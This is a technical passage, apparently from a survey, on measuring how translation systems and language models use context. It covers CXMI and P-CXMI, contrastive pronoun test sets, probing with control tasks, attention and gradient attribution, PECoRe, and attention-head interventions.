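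Lupo and colleagues reduced the problem with context discounting. In training, they multiplied the loss on the context sentences by 0.01, so the system learned mainly from its translation of the current sentence. A two-sentence system trained this way scored only 0.68 points lower on three-sentence windows and 1.06 lower on four-sentence windows. It still used context, with an accuracy of 60.3% on test items whose translation depends on earlier sentences, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary system.

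Language models can fail in the same way on texts longer than those they were trained on. Meta's Llama-2-7B was trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. On an arithmetic task in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), its perplexity exceeded 100 at 8,192 tokens. Position interpolation reduced this to 4.39 by rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position so that a longer text fits the range used in training.

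At 16,384 tokens, interpolation lowered perplexity from over 100 to 15.38, but the model still could not do the task. Its perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 it would have had by guessing evenly among the ten digits. So a correction for length can make the overall score look reasonable without restoring the ability the researcher wants to measure.

Contexts that are too short cause the same problem. With only 13 tokens of context, Khandelwal and colleagues' model had a perplexity 25% higher than with unlimited context. In a 2017 study by Ciprian Chelba and colleagues, an LSTM trained on short contexts was only 8% worse at the same length. The two models differed in other ways, but Khandelwal and colleagues thought the training explained the gap. They described all the performance losses they measured as upper bounds, which training on altered contexts would probably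 lower.

There are several remedies, and some need no extra training. Cífka and Liutkus noted that developers of large language models usually join their training documents together and cut the result into fixed-length chunks. These models have often seen text that starts in the middle of a document, so researchers can shorten their context fairly. For models trained differently, Cífka and Liutkus suggested further training on text with randomly shifted starting points. Vakilian and colleagues gave their models the complete text but blocked access to the earlier tokens, so that each remaining token kept its original position number.

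The most thorough remedy is to train a new model for every version of the context, as O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, did. They trained models with the design of GPT-2 on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The models received 512 older tokens, altered in some way, followed by up to 512 intact ones. One comparison model received the older tokens unaltered and another did not receive them at all. The researchers then calculated how much of the older text's benefit each alteration destroyed:

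share lost = [L(altered) − L(intact)] / [L(removed) − L(intact)]

With the invented losses from the previous table, shuffling the older words removes a third of their benefit, since (3.38 − 3.36) / (3.42 − 3.36) = 1/3. The next table gives the shares that O'Connor and Andreas found. The number of intact tokens between the altered text and the target is up to 256 in the middle column and 256 to 512 in the right-hand column.

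| Change to the older 512 tokens | Lost, nearer targets | Lost, farther targets |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% | none |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace with still earlier text from the same source | 55% | 69% |

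The last row is a demanding random-context control, because the replacement text usually has the same topic. The replacement still removed more than half of the benefit, so distant context does more than indicate the topic. Nouns carried much of the useful information, while sentence order mattered little. The large percentages for farther targets are shares of a small benefit, since increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. The paper's abstract reports a loss below 15% from shuffling words within sentences, but its detailed results give 55% for the farther targets.

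For those targets, keeping only the nouns, or only the content words, gave slightly better predictions than the full text. Deleting words cannot add information, so something else must explain the improvement. O'Connor and Andreas suspected that their models had memorised too many details of the training text, and that simpler contexts reduced this problem.

They also tested the alterations as Khandelwal and colleagues had, on a single model that had not been trained on them. Deleting classes of words hurt this model much more than the retrained ones, including in cases where the retrained models had lost nothing. Retraining shows how much a model of this kind could learn to get from the altered text, which is closer to needed context, while testing an existing model shows how much that model depends on the text in its usual form.

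Retraining has its own drawback, because the length of the training context also affects what a model stores in its parameters. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of up to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of old books, changing only the window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They tested the models on standard benchmarks without any extra context. Scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at windows of about 2,048 tokens, and next-word prediction was best at about 8,192. Two models with different training windows can therefore perform differently even on a text short enough for both.

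The same group then further trained larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in fields such as law and health, with eight documents before each question. When all eight came from the right field, the models did better on new questions with helpful documents but worse on questions with no documents. Removing the context from such a model lowers its score more than it would for a model trained with irrelevant documents, even with the same questions and documents.

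## How much information does context add to a translation?

Conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI) is the average drop in the surprisal of a reference translation when the system also receives the context. It comes from research into which languages are hard to translate.

### Cross-mutual information

*It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) compared translation between English and 20 other European languages, using debates of the European Parliament. The researchers used cross-entropy, the average surprisal that a model gives to the reference translations in a test set. They chose it over BLEU because languages differ in how many words they need for the same meaning, so BLEU scores for different target languages can't be compared.

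Cross-entropy has its own problem, since some languages are harder to predict than others even when no translation is involved. Bugliarello and colleagues therefore subtracted it from the cross-entropy of a model that has no source sentence:

XMI(*S* → *T*) = H_LM(*T*) − H_MT(*T* | *S*)

Cross-mutual information (XMI) is the number of bits that the source sentence contributes to predicting the target. It equals H_LM(*T*) − H_MT(*T* | *S*), where H_LM(*T*) is the cross-entropy of the target sentences under a language model and H_MT(*T* | *S*) is their cross-entropy under a translation system that also receives the source. English sentences averaged 154.2 bits under the language model and 62.0 under a Finnish-to-English system, so the Finnish source contributed about 92 bits. Finnish sentences averaged 158.6 and 60.6 bits, so the English source contributed 98. By this measure, translating from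 English to Finnish was easier, although its BLEU score was lower (30.5 against 38.2).

XMI is modelled on mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. True mutual information is the same in both directions, but computing it requires the true probabilities of sentences, which nobody knows. A model's cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, and the gap depends on the model. XMI therefore reflects the model's weaknesses as well as the languages.

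### CXMI and P-CXMI

Fernandes and colleagues adapted XMI to ask how much the context contributes when the system already has the source sentence:

CXMI(*C* → *Y* | *X*) = H_A(*Y* | *X*) − H_C(*Y* | *X*, *C*)

*X* is the source sentence, *Y* its reference translation and *C* the context. H_A is the cross-entropy of a model without context, and H_C that of a model with it. To estimate CXMI from a test set of *N* sentences, researchers average a log-ratio of probabilities:

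CXMI ≈ (1/*N*) Σ log [*q*_C(*y* | *x*, *C*) / *q*_A(*y* | *x*)]

The sum runs over the test sentences, and *q*_C and *q*_A are the probabilities that the two models give to each reference translation. In *When Does Translation Require Context?*, the same group left out the averaging to get a value for a single sentence, which they called P-CXMI (the P stands for "pointwise"). The version for the *i*-th word of the translation is:

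P-CXMI(*i*) = log [*q*_C(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁, *x*, *C*) / *q*_A(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)]

The values for the words add up to the value for the sentence. The group used the word values to search TED talks for context-dependent words, and that search led to MuDA, a set of programs that tag such words automatically.

Suppose a system translating the subtitle about the tangled hair gives *Sie* a probability of 0.02 without context and 0.08 with the sentence about the bat. The gain is log₂(0.08/0.02) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A pronoun whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 also gains 2 bits. With context, the system will almost certainly write the right pronoun in the second case but probably not in the first.

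Averaging makes such gains look small. If context adds 2 bits for the pronoun in a 20-word sentence and changes nothing else, the gain is 0.1 bits per word. If only one sentence in ten contains such a pronoun, the average over the test set is 0.2 bits per sentence, or 0.01 bits per word. A system can therefore use context well wherever it is needed and still have a CXMI close to zero.

Small losses on other words can also outweigh the gain. If the context lowers the probability of each of the other 19 words by a tenth, each loses about 0.15 bits, for a total of 2.9 bits. The P-CXMI of the sentence is then −0.9, even though the context made the pronoun more likely.

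A negative CXMI means that the reference translation became less probable when the system received the context. A system that ignored the context would score exactly zero. In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae put five previous sentences in front of each input to an English–German system trained only on single sentences. Its CXMI was −2.10 because it had never learned to handle such input.

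### Why one model is better than two

The formula allows *q*_A and *q*_C to be two different systems, one with context and one without. But two systems can also differ in design, training and random initialization, any of which could change the probabilities. A positive difference might then mean only that one system was better than the other.

Fernandes and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single system for both terms. They randomly varied the number of context sentences during training, so the system learned to translate with and without context. Any difference between its two scores then comes from the context rather than from unfamiliar input.

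### Measurements for German and French

Fernandes and colleagues tested translation from English into German and French. They trained their systems on about 200,000 sentence pairs per language from TED talks and tested them on talks from a different year. Critics had argued that context seems to help mainly when systems are weak, so the researchers also built larger systems. They trained these first on web text, with about 82 million sentence pairs for German and 104 million for French, and then on the talks. For each language they measured source-side and target-side context separately, with up to four preceding sentences.

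CXMI rose most when the context grew from no sentences to one. Further sentences added less, and in the smaller systems a longer source-side context even lowered CXMI. Pretraining on web text increased the use of target-side context, but the pretrained systems could barely use source-side context. The researchers concluded that one or two previous sentences are useful and that systems use target-side context slightly more than source-side context.

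Few sentences in the survey by Castilho and colleagues needed a third or fourth preceding sentence as context, so even an ideal system would gain little on average from having them. The flattening therefore does not show that the systems failed to use distant context when a translation required it.

Fernandes and colleagues checked whether CXMI measures what it is meant to by comparing it with results on contrastive test sets. Each item in these sets pairs a correct translation with a wrong one that only the context can rule out, and a system passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. The researchers correlated each item's CXMI with whether a system passed it with context but failed it without. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent wording in French. CXMI is therefore somewhat related to results on this stricter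 test, but it would be a poor predictor of whether context corrects a particular sentence.

### Context-aware word dropout

Because the systems used so little context, Fernandes and colleagues added context-aware word dropout to the training. This method replaces randomly chosen words of the current source sentence with a placeholder and leaves the context intact. A system that is missing part of the sentence has more to gain from the surrounding text. The masking stops after training, so any increase in context use at test time is learned.

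CXMI rose with the share of masked words at every length of target-side context tested. The next table shows the effect on English–German translation quality. The systems with context received the previous source sentence and its translation. The pronoun test offered a choice of *er*, *sie* or *es*.

| System | BLEU, no masking | BLEU, 10% masked | Pronouns right, no masking | Pronouns right, 10% masked |
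|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks only, no context | 26.36 | 27.26 | 42.96% | not reported |
| Talks only, with context | 26.85 | 27.72 | 61.06% | 66.00% |
| Pretrained, no context | 35.10 | 35.15 | 46.57% | not reported |
| Pretrained, with context | 34.47 | 34.51 | 80.33% | 80.35% |

Among the systems trained only on talks, masking raised BLEU by 0.87 points for the system with context and by 0.90 for the one without, so most of the gain came from a general benefit of noisy training. The five-point rise in pronoun accuracy is better evidence that the system with context learned to rely more on that context.

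Masking words helped pretrained systems slightly or not at all. Fernandes and colleagues wrote that it always improved these systems, but their results include exceptions. One pretrained German system, which received only the previous translated sentence, scored 35.22 BLEU without masking, 34.92 with 10% of words masked and 34.75 with 20%.

Masking helped most clearly with a system that had a separate component for reading the context. With ordinary training, it got 42.85% of the German pronouns right, no better than a system without context. When trained with 20% of words masked, it got 47.57% right.

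The method in *Importance-Aware Data Augmentation for Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2024) masks or replaces words based on estimates of their importance. It outperformed both random masking and random replacement on three document-level benchmarks.

### Context other than neighbouring sentences

The context in CXMI does not have to be text from the document. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (Honda, Fernandes and Zerva, 2023) extended the measure to facts about the situation. Japanese has elaborate polite forms that depend on who is speaking to whom, which an English sentence often does not show. The researchers adapted mBART-50, a multilingual translation model, to 20,000 sentences of business dialogue. The model's input included up to four preceding sentences and, in some versions, a tag for the type of scene (such as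 a phone call or a meeting), tags showing whether the speaker had changed, or both.

They then calculated the gain from each addition, called CXMI, by comparing the model's probabilities with and without it. The scene tag gave a positive CXMI at every context length, but the speaker tags did so only when the context was a single sentence. Combining both kinds of tag with two preceding sentences gave the best translations, with a COMET score of 0.740, compared with 0.725 for the model without context.

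The results for ordinary preceding sentences were less encouraging:

| Preceding sentences | CXMI, source side | COMET, source side | CXMI, target side | COMET, target side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.724 | 0.65 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.724 | 0.76 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.727 | 0.83 | 0.704 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.727 | 0.88 | 0.710 |

CXMI rose with every added sentence, but translation quality stayed flat with source-side context and fell with target-side context. One possible reason is that the target-side context consisted of human translations of the earlier sentences. These reveal the translator's vocabulary and level of politeness, which could make the reference wording more probable without improving the model's own translation.

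The target side's advantage also depended on the data. On a second set of dialogues, from recorded meetings, one sentence of source-side context gave a CXMI of 0.24, and one sentence of target-side context gave 0.07. With four sentences, target-side context again had the higher CXMI, at 0.48 against 0.34.

Honda and colleagues also calculated P-CXMI for polite expressions alone. It was 0.05 to 0.07 per expression at every context length. These values cannot be compared with the CXMI values, which are averages per sentence. The largest gains were for *ukaga*, part of a humble verb for visiting or asking. In one example, a man named Takada tells a client he will come to their office at five o'clock. Without context, the model left out the visit and had Takada introduce himself. With two preceding sentences, it used the humble verb.

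The context can also be an image. *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2026) uses P-CXMI to compare the probability of each translated word with and without the image. Most values were close to zero and a few were very high, as expected if few words depend on the image. The measure identified many of the words that needed the image, but it missed some and flagged others that did not need it.

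### Limits of the measure

CXMI is computed on a reference translation rather than on the system's own output. Bugliarello and colleagues gave this as one reason translation researchers had avoided cross-entropy, since those researchers usually care about the quality of the output. A rise in the reference's probability may not change what the system writes, as with the pronoun at 0.08, and a good translation worded differently from the reference gets no credit.

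One alternative is to score the system's own output. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) had English–French systems translate with context, then calculated how probable each output word was without it. They compared several measures with human annotations of which words depended on context. P-CXMI agreed well with the annotations on sentences that a system got right only with context, but less well on the full test sets. KL divergence over the whole vocabulary agreed with them as well as P-CXMI did, or better.

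Pombal, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *A Context-aware Framework for Translation-mediated Conversations*, tested whether such measures predict when context improves a translation. They trained a language model, TowerChat, to translate customer-service chats with the earlier conversation in its prompt. When P-CXMI was positive, TowerChat's translations scored higher on COMET with context than without, and when it was negative, they scored lower. But P-CXMI requires a reference translation, which a live chat service does not have.

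Pombal and colleagues therefore tried a version without a reference. They had the model translate each message with and without context, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two translations. When TowerChat gave the translation with context a higher probability, that translation was usually better. The test failed for TowerInstruct, a related model without the chat training, whose translations were best without context regardless of the probabilities.

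These results point to another weakness. The measure depends on calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Two systems might both choose the wrong pronoun without context and the right one with it. A cautious system might raise the right pronoun's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.6 bits. An overconfident one might raise it from 0.01 to 0.99, a gain of 6.6 bits, although the translations improved equally. For this reason, Mohammed and Niculae compared only the signs of CXMI values across models. In the experiments with pictures, P-CXMI also differed far more between models than between language directions.

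Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Need Context?*, tried to avoid translation models. They used a program that links each word of a human translation to words in the source, and checked whether links moved to a neighbouring sentence when they added one. For German to English, adding the previous sentence reduced the average number of links per pronoun by 13.4%, while adding a random sentence reduced it by 8.5%. For English to Hindi, both reduced it by 11.5%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the linking program, which can match similar words even in unrelated sentences.

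CXMI can also be positive for reasons unrelated to meaning. Mohammed and Niculae tested an English–French system that read the context with separate components. Its CXMI was +0.002 with both the true context and random tokens, so random tokens improved its probabilities as much as the true context did. Another of their systems, which read the context and the current sentence as one text, had a CXMI of +0.006 with the true context and −0.320 with random tokens. Comparing true and random context distinguishes the two cases, but we cannot tell from it whether the true context helped with a pronoun or only with the topic.

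Even a reliable P-CXMI shows only which translated word's probability changed, not which context words changed it. If the passage about the bat also mentioned a woman, that mention could be why *Sie* became more probable, since *sie* also means "she" in German.

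## How can one tell which words in the context a model relied on?

A passage may mention both a bat and a woman before a system translates "it" as *Sie*. To find out which noun led to that choice, researchers can design test items around a single dependency, examine the model's internal vectors, score each input word for its influence, or change the words and see how the output changes.

### Contrastive test sets

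Müller and colleagues used software instead of annotators to build ContraPro, a set of 12,000 pronouns from film subtitles. The software matched English words to German ones and worked out which noun each pronoun referred to. The researchers kept cases in which "it" referred to a noun and corresponded to *er*, *sie* or *es*, and drew 4,000 for each German pronoun. They made two wrong versions of each translation by swapping the pronoun. For the bat subtitle, a system scores *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen* and the same sentence beginning with *Er* or *Es*. The researchers also changed possessives such as *seine* to match the new pronoun, because a system could otherwise reject a wrong version as ungrammatical without using context.

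A system passes an item only if it gives the correct version the highest probability, so guessing would score 33%. A system without context scored 44% and the best context-aware system scored 60%, though their BLEU scores on one set of news articles differed by only 1.2 points.

The system without context had no access to the noun, yet it scored 38% when the noun was one sentence back and 67% when it was more than three sentences back. *Es* is the right answer for 27% of the nearer items and 75% of the more distant ones, so a system that favours *es* does better at long distances.

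A context-aware system can also pass without access to the noun. In one item, the lines are "What's with the door?", "It won't open" and "Is it locked?" The German word for door, *Tür*, is feminine, so the "it" in the last line should be translated as *sie*. A system with one sentence of context has no access to *Tür* when it translates that line, but it can get the pronoun right by copying *Sie* from the German translation of the line before.

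Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, looked for common errors before building their tests. A sentence-level system translated 2,000 pairs of consecutive subtitles from English into Russian, and annotators judged the translations separately and then together. In 7% of the pairs, both translations were good alone but not together. The main causes were words such as "you" whose meaning depends on the speaker and situation (37% of these cases), omitted words (29%) and inconsistent wording (14%).

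A system cannot do well on their 3,000 politeness items by always guessing the more common form. Russian, like French, has a familiar and a formal "you". For each passage, the researchers prepared one translation that is familiar throughout and one that is formal throughout, then made a wrong version of each by switching the form in the last sentence. A system without context picks the same last sentence both times, so it is right once and scores 50%. The researchers' context-aware system scored 81.6%, although its BLEU score was almost the same as the sentence-level system's (32.38 against 32.40). On items with an omitted verb, such as "We all did" after "you saw what happened", the context-aware system scored 80.0% and the sentence-level system 28.4%.

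### Preferring a translation and producing it

Müller and colleagues warned that a system can score the right translation above the wrong ones and still produce a different one. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, measured this difference by having systems translate ContraPro's English text freely and counting a success if the output contained the right pronoun and neither of the wrong ones. Two of their English–German systems differed only in their training documents. Both learned from German documents with machine-made English versions, and one also learned from bilingual documents collected from the web.

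| Test | With web documents | Without web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among the three given translations | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| Translate freely | 47.8% | 70.5% |
| Continue the reference translation from just before the pronoun | 72.2% | 71.1% |

The top row covers all items, and the other rows cover only those whose noun is in an earlier sentence. When translating freely, the system with web documents got 94% of the *es* cases right but only 21% of the *er* cases, probably because it wrote *es* too often. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied the reference translation up to the pronoun. Contrastive scoring also supplies a human translation of the context, so it may overstate how well a system handles pronouns when it relies on its own translations of earlier sentences.

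Free translation is also an imperfect test, because a good translation may avoid the pronoun and a bad one may contain it for an unrelated reason.

Some contrastive items come closer to identifying the particular word a model relied on. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review, describes hand-made English–French items by Rachel Bawden and colleagues. In these items, the preceding sentence has four French translations, two with a masculine noun and two with a feminine one. If a system's preference between *il* and *elle* changes with the noun's gender, the system must be responding to the French noun or to a word that agrees with it.

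### Probing a model's vectors

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier or similarity test applied to these vectors. To probe for the senses of "bank", a researcher collects sentences in which people have labelled the word's sense, runs them through the model and records the vector at "bank". A classifier trained on some of these vectors then predicts the sense in the remaining sentences. Since the word is always "bank", any information about its sense must come from the context.

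The researcher can also average the vectors for each labelled sense, without training a classifier. A new occurrence then gets the sense with the closest average, usually measured by cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "bank" in "She fished from the bank" has a similarity of 0.71 to the average vector for the river sense and 0.58 to the average for the money sense. If hiding "fished" changes these to 0.60 and 0.64, the predicted sense switches from river to money, so "fished" had moved the vector towards the river sense.

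Averaging leaves little room for memorising the labels, but a trained classifier can find distinctions that simple distances don't show. Wiedemann and colleagues used a similar method on BERT, comparing each occurrence with individual labelled examples. According to Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, this worked well, but Wiedemann and colleagues argued that further improvement would need a more complex method.

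Storer and Zimmerman tracked how a word's vector changes as a sentence grows. They used RoBERTa, a model in the BERT family, and recomputed the vector after each added word. They tested garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation at first. A well-known example is "The old man the boats", in which "man" is a verb. A classifier given the sequence of changes distinguished these sentences almost perfectly from unambiguous versions, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the order of the changes. This method shows when a word's vector changes, but not whether the change affects the model's output.

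### What a successful probe shows

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a different objection, that an accurate probe may have learned the task itself. A powerful probe can recognise each word from its vector and memorise the answer for it. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, such as noun or verb, that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe should be able to get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

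On vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right, a difference, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, got 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's accuracy on the real tags is much better evidence about ELMo, because that probe was far less able to learn random tags.

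Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from vectors that make it easier to identify individual words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. Its prompt-based probe got 74% of those tags right, which made it look unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors, instead of relying on accuracy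 alone.

A control task has to target the shortcut available to the probe being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes whose labels depended partly on the position in a chain of reasoning, so one of its controls shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. For word senses, the shortcut is to recognise the word and predict its most common sense. A suitable control would shuffle the sense labels among occurrences of the same word, which keeps the frequency of each sense but breaks the link between sense and context.

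Even a selective probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information, not that the model uses it. Hewitt and Liang did not test whether the model uses it. A translation system's vector for "it" could contain the gender of *Fledermaus* even if the part of the system that writes the German does not use that information. The probe would be accurate, but the translation could still begin with the wrong pronoun, *Es*.

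### Attribution and attention

Attribution methods score each input word by how much it contributed to an output. Gradient methods calculate how much the output probability would change if the word's vector changed very slightly. Other methods delete or replace the word and measure the change directly.

Many studies instead use attention weights, which transformers compute anyway. When a transformer updates the vector of one token, it takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate weights. A large weight on "report" when a system writes *il* suggests that the system relied on "report" but doesn't prove it, because the weights only describe how information is mixed at one point in the network, and later computation may not use that information.

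### Comparing attention with human translators

To judge attribution scores, researchers need to know which words should matter. Yin and colleagues asked 20 professional English–French translators to choose between two French translations of a sentence and highlight the words that helped them decide. The two translations differed either in a pronoun or in the sense of an ambiguous word. Each translator received 400 examples, with one of five amounts of context. All the context came before the sentence, and any French context was the translation of the earlier English text.

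| Earlier sentences shown | Pronouns right | Not at all confident | Senses right | Not at all confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 27.0% | 88.7% | 7.0% |
| One in English | 90.6% | 13.2% | 88.7% | 6.5% |
| One in French | 93.0% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 6.7% |
| One in each language | 93.6% | 6.7% | 87.1% | 6.5% |
| Five in each language | 95.9% | 2.8% | 88.7% | 5.9% |

For pronouns, one earlier sentence gave most of the improvement. The translators chose correctly 96.0% of the time when the text contained the noun the pronoun referred to, and 75.4% when it did not. For word senses, earlier sentences made no significant difference, which suggests that the sentence itself usually contained enough information. However, Yin and colleagues generated the word-sense items automatically, and in some of them the "previous" sentences did not belong to the passage.

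When translators highlighted the context words they used to translate pronouns, they mostly marked the noun that the pronoun referred to. They marked it about three times as often in French, where the noun shows its gender, as in English. For word senses, they mostly marked words in the current sentence. Different translators agreed on 91% of the pronoun answers, but the average overlap between their highlighted words was only 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the F1 score), so even a perfect attribution method could not match all of them.

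Yin and colleagues then compared the highlights with the attention of a transformer that received the same five sentences in each language. On 1,000 pronoun examples, they added up the attention that each head gave to the highlighted words. Spreading attention evenly over all the tokens would give 0.04. The highest total was 0.61 for heads attending within the English text, but only 0.13 for heads attending from the French to the English and 0.10 for heads attending within the French. The system therefore attended little to the French words that the translators found most useful. Each figure comes from the best of many heads, so a typical head would score lower.

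Next, the researchers trained models to attend to the highlighted words by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows as the model's attention departs from the translators' choices. One model was trained this way from the beginning, and another only after ordinary translation training. In the second model, attention from the French text to highlighted English words rose to 0.63. Attention to highlighted words rose to 0.31 within the French text but fell slightly to 0.53 within the English text.

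This training also improved pronouns in the models' own translations. The pronoun F1 score was 0.36 for the ordinary model, 0.42 for the model trained on highlights from the start and 0.48 for the one trained on them later. Their BLEU scores were 33.5, 33.9 and 32.3, respectively. The highlights came from pronoun examples, and neither model trained on them improved significantly at choosing word senses. In the example about "her report", a model trained on the highlights wrote the correct *il*, and its attention was highest on "report".

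To test whether the models depended on the highlighted words, Yin and colleagues hid parts of the context and measured accuracy on pairs of translations:

| Context hidden | Ordinary model | Highlights from the start | Highlights added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Highlighted words | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Random words (10% chance each) | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
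| All the context | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

Hiding the highlighted words hurt the ordinary model about as much as hiding random words. It benefited from the context, but not particularly from the words that people use. The model trained on highlights lost almost 32 points when they were hidden, and did worse than when all the context was hidden. It probably relied on misleading words when the right ones were missing.

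Hiding the English context hurt the ordinary model more than hiding the French context, the opposite of what one would expect from the translators' highlights. Yin and colleagues pointed out that the translators were choosing between finished translations, while the model had learned to translate. People might also rely more on the source text when they translate than when they choose between translations.

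### PECoRe

Yin and colleagues knew in advance which word to examine, because every item was about a chosen pronoun or noun. In ordinary text, researchers first have to find the words that depend on context. PECoRe, a method by Sarti and colleagues, does this in two steps.

PECoRe first compares a translation system's predictions for each word of its output with and without the context. Suppose the system writes *Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?* ("Are they at the hotel?"), with the feminine *elles*. The predictions change a great deal for *elles* but very little for *hôtel*. PECoRe marks words whose change is well above the average for the sentence, for example by more than one standard deviation.

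Second, PECoRe traces each marked word to its cues. It keeps the translation up to that word, here *Sont-*, and compares the system's predictions for the next word with and without the context. Without it, the system would continue with the masculine *ils*. A gradient method then scores each context token *c*:

score(*c*) = ‖∂*D* / ∂*c*‖

*D* is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and a token's score is the size of *D*'s gradient with respect to the token's vector. A token scores high if a slight change in its vector would strongly affect how much the context changes the predictions. Tokens that score well above average count as cues. A cue might be a feminine noun earlier in the text.

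Sarti and colleagues compared both steps with human annotations on 250 of Yin and colleagues' examples and 400 hand-made ones. With the context, one of their systems chose the right pronoun in 83% of the 250 examples, but the context was necessary in only 58% of the 250. In the other 25%, the system was also right without the context, often because it defaulted to the masculine.

In the second step, gradient scores agreed with the annotators most consistently, although agreement varied a lot between examples. When the researchers used the words PECoRe had marked instead of those the annotators had marked, agreement fell most for attention from the best head. Some apparent errors in the first step were gaps in the annotations. PECoRe had marked French *vous* and *toi*, whose level of politeness depends on earlier sentences, but the annotators had labelled only gender.

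In ordinary Wikipedia text, PECoRe also found cases where context caused translation errors. One system used the feminine *elles* for a king and a lady, where French requires the masculine *ils*, because the previous sentence mentioned "a mob of market women". Another system turned a rugby score of 26-00 into "26:00", an error that pronoun tests could not have revealed and that PECoRe traced to a starting time of 10:00 in the previous sentence.

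Agreement with people measures an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the way the model reached its output. Sarti and colleagues give the phrase "A report about the Impressionists", which must continue with "has". People would name "report" as the reason, but a model might rely on "A", since a singular noun always follows it. An attribution method that pointed to "A" would disagree with people but could still be right about the model.

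### Changing attention heads

Faithfulness is easier to test by changing the model. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues examined every attention head in an English–German system with 144 heads and a larger multilingual system (*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, 2024). They measured how much attention each head gave to the words relevant to a pronoun, such as the noun it refers to. They then set that attention to almost none (0.01) or almost all (0.99) and measured accuracy on ContraPro. They also tested the larger system on French pronouns.

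Several heads attended strongly to the relevant words, but changing how much they did so had no effect on accuracy. In the English–German system, the most influential head attended from the German pronoun to the noun in the German text. Reducing this attention lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and increasing it raised accuracy by more than 5. Other heads gave the noun little attention but improved accuracy when the researchers forced them to attend to it.

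High attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to matter. The correlation between a head's attention and correct answers was also an unreliable guide, since changing some heads with a low correlation had a large effect. Further training of selected heads raised accuracy by up to 5 points without reducing translation quality, so the systems had not been making full use of their existing heads.

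The most influential attention heads were in the part of the system that reads the translation so far. This matches the translators, who relied on the French context, but not the ordinary model in Yin and colleagues' masking test, which depended more on the English. The two studies used different systems and languages, and Mąka and colleagues supplied human translations of the earlier sentences. A system working from its own translations might behave differently.

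### Where the methods can disagree

In the passage with the bat and the woman, the system would pass a contrastive item because *Sie* is more probable than *Er* or *Es*. A probe might find feminine gender in the vector for "it" without showing which noun it came from. Attention might be highest on "woman" and the gradient score highest on "bat". These results could all be correct, because the methods measure different things.

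Replacing the nouns gives more direct evidence. If the researcher turns the bat into a dog (*Hund*, masculine) in both languages and the system switches to *Er*, it was relying on the bat. If it keeps *Sie*, the woman may have been enough. Changing only one noun at a time can still mislead, as these invented probabilities show:

| Feminine nouns in the passage | Probability of *Sie* |
|---|---|
| Bat and woman | 0.90 |
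| Bat only | 0.85 |
| Woman only | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

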